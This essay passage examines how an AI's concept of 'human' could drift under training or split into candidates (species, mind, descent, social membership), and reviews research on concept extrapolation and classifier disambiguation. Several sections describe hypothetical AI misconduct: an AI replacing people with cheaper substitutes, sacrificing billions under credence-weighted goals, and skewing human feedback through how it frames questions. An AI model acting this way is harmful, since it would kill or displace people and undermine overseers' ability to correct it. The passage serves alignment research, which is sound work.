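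There seems to be no comparable study of how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, affects a model's features for people. A change at this stage could be especially serious, because learning to predict text limits how far a model's use of “human” can drift from writers' use, but a reward may impose no such limit. Suppose an agent loses points for harming people, but the scoring program registers only injuries that appear on camera. Training gives the agent no reason to keep treating people off camera as people when it plans.

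## What follows if “human” splits into several concepts?

An AI could also lose the concept of “human” by learning a distinction that nobody had needed before. Its old concept would then match two or more new ones, and nothing in its earlier use of the word would show which one the word had referred to. Concepts in physics have split this way several times.

### Newton's “mass”

The philosopher Hartry Field described one such case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's physics has a single quantity called mass, but Einstein's has two that the word could refer to. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass increases with an object's speed. Newtonians believed that mass was the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum was mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass.

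At ordinary speeds the two quantities are almost equal. For a spacecraft travelling at 10 kilometres a second, they differ by less than one part in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% greater. Newtonians never dealt with objects moving that fast, so their use of “mass” didn't favour either quantity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Field concluded that there is no fact about which one they meant, and that their word “partially refers” to both.

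Newtonians could still say true things about mass, because an old concept works wherever the new ones agree. In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field discusses the earlier split between mass and weight. Before Newton, people used “heavier than” almost entirely for things on the Earth's surface, where more massive objects also weigh more. If one rock has both more mass and more weight than another, it is definitely heavier in their sense. But a rock on the Moon can have more mass and less weight than a rock on Earth, and then there is no fact about whether it is heavier in their sense.

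Newton separated mass from weight, and Einstein then split the concept of mass. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions we miss, so some of our terms may already be indeterminate.

### Four candidates for “human”

“Human” could split in the same way. At least four candidate concepts cover nearly everyone now alive:

- an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*
- a being with a human-like mind
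- a descendant of humans
- a recognised member of human society

An emulated human mind isn't an organism, and an early embryo is an organism without a human-like mind. It is unclear whether a software copy of a person is that person's descendant, so the concepts that “human” splits into may split further.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that every human concept outside mathematics can split in this way, because each refers to a collection of features that happen to occur together. Their main example is death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and occurred together with other signs, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons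 for causing deaths. Doctors now generally use brain death, but they would have to change the definition again if someone invented a way to rebuild brains.

Scientists can drop a concept that no longer helps, as chemists dropped phlogiston, but an AI with a goal about humans can't drop "human" without also dropping the goal. To keep the goal, it has to replace the old concept with one of the new ones or some mixture of them.

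### Whose wishes count

The choice has a large effect on an extrapolation base. Suppose there are 8 billion embodied people and 80 billion emulated minds, and an AI gives equal weight to everyone in the base. Leaving aside smaller disputed groups such as embryos, the shares are:

| Who is in the base | Size | Embodied people's share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms of our species | 8 billion | 100% |
| Recognised members of society, if governments recognise a quarter of emulated minds | 28 billion | 29% |
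| Beings with human-like minds | 88 billion | 9% |

The broadest base gives embodied people one-eleventh of the weight. Suppose 90% of them want to keep the Earth's farmland and forests, while 90% of emulated minds would rather cover the land with data centres. Support for keeping the farmland and forests is then 90% in the narrow base and 17% in the broadest one. The builders' choice of concept would decide the outcome before the AI had considered anyone's reasons.

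Biological humans and emulated minds might well want different things, even if every emulated mind began as a copy of someone. Emulated minds need electricity but not food, for example. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant suggests that an uploaded person's concepts could also drift from ours if the simulation was imperfect and details of the computer affected their thinking.

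How the AI counts copies matters as much as which concept it uses. If the 80 billion emulated minds are copies of only 1,000 people, and the AI gives each original person a single share, embodied people keep nearly all the weight under any of the candidate concepts. If every running copy gets a share, anyone who can pay for the hardware can gain influence by copying themselves. Doubling the number of emulated minds would then cut embodied people's weight from 1/11 of the total to 1/21.

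Beings outside the base wouldn't necessarily suffer. If embodied people cared about emulated minds, or would after more thought, an AI acting on their extrapolated wishes would look after those minds too. But emulated minds would then depend entirely on other people's goodwill. In a base of 88 billion, embodied people would depend almost as much on others' goodwill.

### How an AI could replace people

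The split could also threaten people's survival. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth warns about AI systems so much more powerful than people that we have almost no bargaining power, and supposes that their world models can't faithfully express human concepts. If such an AI wants to keep humans around for their own sake, it wants whatever fits its own concept of “humans”, so it would replace us with things that also fit but use fewer resources.

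Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI's goal is to have as many happy "humans" as possible, and it controls 16 trillion watts of power. Keeping a person alive and happy takes 2,000 watts, so the AI can support 8 billion people. If something else that fits its concept of "human" takes only 10 watts, the AI could support 1.6 trillion of these instead. It would then have a strong incentive to replace people, even if it didn't dislike them, because the power needed for one person could support 200 substitutes.

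An AI would replace people in this way only if several conditions held. Something that needs fewer resources than a person must fit the AI's concept of “human”, and the AI must be able to make it. The AI's goal must concern a kind of being rather than particular individuals, since substitutes would not help an AI whose goal was to keep these 8 billion people alive. The AI must also have a use for the resources it saves, whether to make more “humans” or to pursue some other goal. Finally, people must be unable to stop it. A goal that penalized harming anyone now alive heavily enough would block the replacement, but the builders would then have to specify who counts as “anyone”.

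Wentworth describes this as a danger in a world where the natural abstraction hypothesis fails. He puts perhaps 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right that it fails, in which case a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him. He admits that his story exaggerates how untranslatable our concepts would be. In such a world, he expects that a faithful translation would exist but be very long in the AI's internal language, so builders would need great precision to give the AI the right concept.

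A split concept could cause a replacement even if the hypothesis is true. An AI might understand all four candidates as well as we do and have a goal that refers to human-like minds. It could destructively scan everyone's brain and run the copies on efficient hardware. By its own standard, everyone would have survived. Some people would agree, but others would say that the AI had killed the whole human race. This doesn't require alien concepts, so the chance of such a replacement could be higher than Wentworth's 10–20%.

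### Fixing one candidate in advance

The simplest response is for the builders to choose one of the concepts and write its definition into the AI's goal. People could then read the definition, argue about it and check whether the AI was following it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that human rights have been relatively easy to extend to new situations because the division between humans and everything else is fairly clear. Some of the biggest fights are over fetuses and embryos, where the division isn't clear. A fixed definition might work well as long as such cases stayed rare.

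The builders could also specify a different concept of "human" for each purpose. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post describes a couple who had both a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce. A priest might say they had never been married, while the participant would say they had. Institutions manage with separate concepts of marriage because each applies its own concept to its own decisions. An AI could similarly take "human" to mean a human organism when it plans food supplies and a human-like mind when it asks for permission.

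Fixed definitions fail when the world changes again. The definition "organism of our species", for example, would become much less precise if people edited their genomes heavily or grew animals partly from human cells. Builders who chose it could end up in Newton's position, having made one distinction before someone discovered another.

A fixed definition also preserves its authors' mistakes. Armstrong points out that one can trace votes for women fairly directly to the words “all men are created equal”, although the men who wrote them did not intend this. An AI that had enforced what those men meant in 1776 would have prevented women from getting the vote.

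### Requiring every candidate, or accepting any

AI builders who don't want to choose between the candidate concepts could include only beings that satisfy all of them. Such beings are definitely human, just as a rock with both more mass and more weight than another is definitely heavier. This rule makes humans much harder to replace, because a substitute would need a human body, a human-like mind, human ancestors and a place in society, and would probably take about as many resources as a person.

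But it excludes anyone who fails a single test. Newborns may not yet have human-like minds in the relevant sense, and a society that refuses to recognise some of its neighbours could remove them from the base. Each extra test also adds errors. If four tests each independently and wrongly exclude 1% of ordinary people, together they exclude about 3.9%, or some 315 million of 8 billion.

Including beings that satisfy *any* of the candidates avoids this. It works best for rules against harm, where protecting a being that turns out not to matter is usually a smaller mistake than killing one that does. As a rule for whose wishes count, it brings back the base of 88 billion. It also lets an AI replace humans with easily made substitutes that pass only the easiest of the four tests. For instance, a government could declare a billion chatbots to be members of society. A loose enough reading of "descendant"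 would even include cells grown in a laboratory from somebody's tumour.

An AI could use both rules, protecting every being that satisfies any candidate but consulting only those that satisfy all of them. We treat children similarly, giving them strong legal protection but no vote. Children can vote once they grow up, but emulated minds would never acquire human bodies, so the arrangement would leave 80 billion beings permanently without a say. Protecting them could still take up a large share of the world's resources.

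In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong imagines that Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with minds different from ours and perhaps different values, so that the concept of human rights was harder to apply. People can respond to such cases by drawing the boundary of “human” widely, or by not creating them. If nobody ever made an emulated mind, the candidate concepts would still apply to nearly all the same individuals. This would take little effort now, but every country and company would have to comply. Once emulated minds exist, removing the disputed cases would mean deleting them.

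### Weighting the candidates

Builders could weight each candidate concept by their credence, or degree of confidence, in it instead of choosing one. Suppose they give 60% to organisms of the species and 40% to human-like minds. They could then work out everyone's share under each concept and take the weighted average. Embodied people get everything under the first concept and 1/11 under the second, so their share is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/11, or about 64%. They would keep at least 60% however many times the emulated minds copied themselves.

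The builders could instead weight each being by the probability that it is human, so that an embodied person counts as 1 and an emulated mind as 0.4. Embodied people then get 8/(8 + 32), or 20%, and further copying of emulated minds can push that share towards zero. The two methods give very different results from the same credences, so the builders would need some other reason to prefer one.

Assigning credences to the different concepts also doesn't prevent replacement if the AI maximises the expected number of humans. Suppose the things that run on 10 watts in the earlier example are emulated minds. The AI is 99% confident that "human" means the species, and gives 1% to the concept that includes any human-like mind. It can use 2,000 watts to support either one person, who is certainly human, or 200 emulated minds, which count as 0.01 × 200 = 2 expected humans. It would therefore replace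 everyone with emulated minds, despite being 99% confident that they aren't human.

Armstrong suggests combining candidates more conservatively, for example by using logarithms to give each candidate's goal diminishing returns. The AI would take the logarithm of the number of humans under each concept, multiply it by its credence in that concept and add the results. Having no embodied people would then be infinitely bad. With 1% credence in human-like minds, the best plan gives 99.5% of the power to embodied people. With 40% credence, it gives them only about 60%, which supports 4.8 billion of the original 8 billion. The rule prevents extinction but would still let the AI sacrifice the other 3.2 billion people.

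Armstrong calls conservative combination a placeholder rather than a full method. He says it works badly when two candidates directly oppose each other, as when one assigns positive value to suffering and the other assigns it negative value. The candidates for “human” are easier to combine because the species concept assigns emulated minds zero value rather than negative value, so the conflict comes from limited resources.

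It is also unclear what the 40% measures. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that even a vague question has a true answer, though we may never be able to discover it. If he is right, builders can be 40% confident that “human” means a human-like mind. Field finds this view “beyond belief”. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, he explores the idea that it is misguided to speculate about questions we think have no determinate answer. He also doubts that the standard model of a rational agent, which assigns a probability to every sentence, suits someone who recognises such questions. On his view, the weights can't be the chances that each meaning is correct. They could still be a fair compromise between people who want different things, but someone would have to decide whose wishes it should reflect.

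### Letting an undisputed group decide

That someone could be the people who count as human under every candidate concept. They could decide together which other beings to include, and could change their minds as they learned more. This would take the decision away from a few designers, who may not realise how unusual their own judgements are. It is also somewhat encouraging that voters have repeatedly extended the vote to people who didn't have it, as in Armstrong's example of women's suffrage.

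Men had a monopoly on voting in many countries for generations, and people who benefit from a monopoly have a reason to keep it. Embodied people who depended on the cheap labour of emulated minds would have a similar reason not to recognise them. If there were 80 billion such minds, the undisputed humans would be at most one-eleventh of the population and would rule over everyone else.

Who is in the group also depends on the list of candidate concepts. Adding “recognised member of society” excludes anyone whom the powerful refuse to recognise, and these are often the people who most need a voice. Leaving it out avoids that problem, but then whoever drew up the list has already made part of the decision. The group might also fail to agree, as people now disagree about embryos.

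### Detecting the split

All of these responses depend on someone noticing the split. Armstrong's work is partly about getting an AI to notice it. He uses *model splintering* to mean the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal when one world model replaces another. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending such a concept safely to the new situation. His essay sequence *Concept Extrapolation* uses the definition of “human beings” in terms of quantum fields as an extreme case, in which the original concept might not make much sense.

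Armstrong told AXRP that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. A repainted car is obviously still a car. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, since physicists now define temperature by how energy changes with entropy, while neuroscientists study why a day feels hot or cold.

He has also sketched a formal way to compare two world models by translating the predictions of each into the terms of the other. For example, if a gas consists of identical atoms, one can derive the ideal gas law from a model of atoms bouncing around, so the new model only refines the old one. If there are several kinds of atom, the old law may turn out to be slightly wrong, and the mismatch shows where. For “human”, a serious mismatch might arise with the first being that has a human-like mind but no human body, which the old model would have given a very low probability.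 Armstrong isn't sure the formalism is useful except as a tool for thinking.

After detecting a change, the AI also needs to work out what its goal could mean now. Armstrong describes an AI that learns its goal from pictures of smiling people with the word “happy” written on them and unsmiling people with the word “sad”. Later it becomes able to change the text. Face and text always matched in training, so the AI can't tell whether its goal was about the faces or the text. Armstrong and his colleagues have published a benchmark in which an AI has to detect such a split and produce several candidate goals.

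He thinks that getting an AI to consider the right interpretation is harder than getting it to choose that interpretation. If an AI is deciding between making videos of happy humans and making actual humans happy, he thinks most of the problem is already solved. He strongly believes, though he says he hasn't proved it, that an AI with a good world model would find the second interpretation fairly easily, because real people explain the training videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. If he is right, builders might be able to specify "human" largely by pointing at some humans.

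### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a machine-learning method for producing such lists. It begins with training pictures that show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. A network could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds, and both rules would label every training picture correctly. Ordinary training produces one rule, usually the simplest, without indicating that another fits.

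Lee and colleagues train one network with two or more outputs, each acting as a separate classifier. All the classifiers must give the right answers on the labelled pictures, while training pushes their answers on new, unlabelled pictures, including some of cows on sand, towards statistical independence. Training them only to disagree wouldn't be enough, because one classifier could reverse all the other's answers while still using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the new pictures on which the classifiers disagree most, and the method keeps the classifier that does best on them. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the classifiers.

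They tested this on photographs of birds, using labelled examples that showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. The new method scored 82.4%. This supports Armstrong's view that producing the right candidate is the hard part, because extra labels helped little when neither network had learned to recognise the birds.

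In another test, the method had to recognise tumours in tissue from a hospital that wasn't in the labelled data. It was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best other method. It did much worse on photographs of celebrities, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, little better than guessing between two answers. Another method reached 81.1% with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

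For "human", a researcher could train several classifiers on ordinary people and obvious non-humans, then give them unlabelled descriptions of embryos, emulated minds and lifelike robots. The mix of descriptions could affect which concepts the classifiers learn. In the invented population described earlier, where a tenth of all beings were emulated minds, "human body" and "human mind" shared 0.617 bits of information. If the unlabelled cases came from that population, training the classifiers to be independent of each other would penalise the correct pair of concepts and might push them towards a different pair. Describing beings with every combination of body and mind in equal numbers would remove the penalty.

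The researcher would also have to think of the relevant cases. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures in which the same digit appears at the top and the bottom. We see two features, but each curve of each digit is also a feature that a classifier could use. The unlabelled pictures show which features can vary independently. If they only separate the top digit from the bottom one, the AI has no reason to consider the left and right halves of a digit separately. An AI that had seen descriptions of emulated minds could likewise be unprepared for a kind of being that nobody had described.

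More recent theory suggests that better training on familiar cases won't remove this limit. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), two models that agree on everything observed can still disagree on what they haven't seen, unless some assumption about the structure of the world links the new cases to the old ones. If the observed cases vary in only some respects, the models' concepts have to match only in those respects. Two AI systems that have seen only ordinary people could therefore disagree about emulated minds.

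The concept may also be split inside a model already. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a *fragmentation score* to measure this. Researchers find the direction that represents a concept in one setting and test whether it works in another. The score is the share of these tests in which the direction does no better than a random baseline, so 0 means that one representation works everywhere and 1 means that none carries over. Suppose a researcher looked for “human” in decisions about rescue, permission and census-taking. If the directions for rescue and permission worked for each other but not for the census, and the census direction worked for neither, four of the six tests would fail and the score would be 0.67. Small samples can make the score too high, because a test counts as a failure whenever there is no clear evidence that the direction carries over.

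### Asking people

Once an AI has a list of candidate concepts and a case that separates them, it can ask people about that case. This is very efficient when people know the answer. A single reply about one emulated mind could settle how the AI treats 80 billion of them, and the AI could leave them all unharmed while it waits.

Anyone can see that a cow in the desert is a cow, but people may have to decide, rather than report, whether an emulated mind is human. Armstrong regards asking people as a practical stopgap for present systems, which are much less intelligent than humans, and says it ultimately won't work. A more capable AI could influence the reply by how it described the case. He suggests using an idealised version of human feedback, which the AI would also have to extrapolate, or combining the candidate concepts conservatively.

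The AI also needs to know whom to ask, which is difficult when the question is who counts as human. It could begin with the people who satisfy every candidate concept, but their answer would be open to the same objections as any other decision by that group. It would also have to ask early, while there are only a few emulated minds and people can still decide whether to allow more copies and how to count them. Once there are 80 billion, perhaps with jobs and property, a decision to leave them out would affect ten times as many beings as took part in it.
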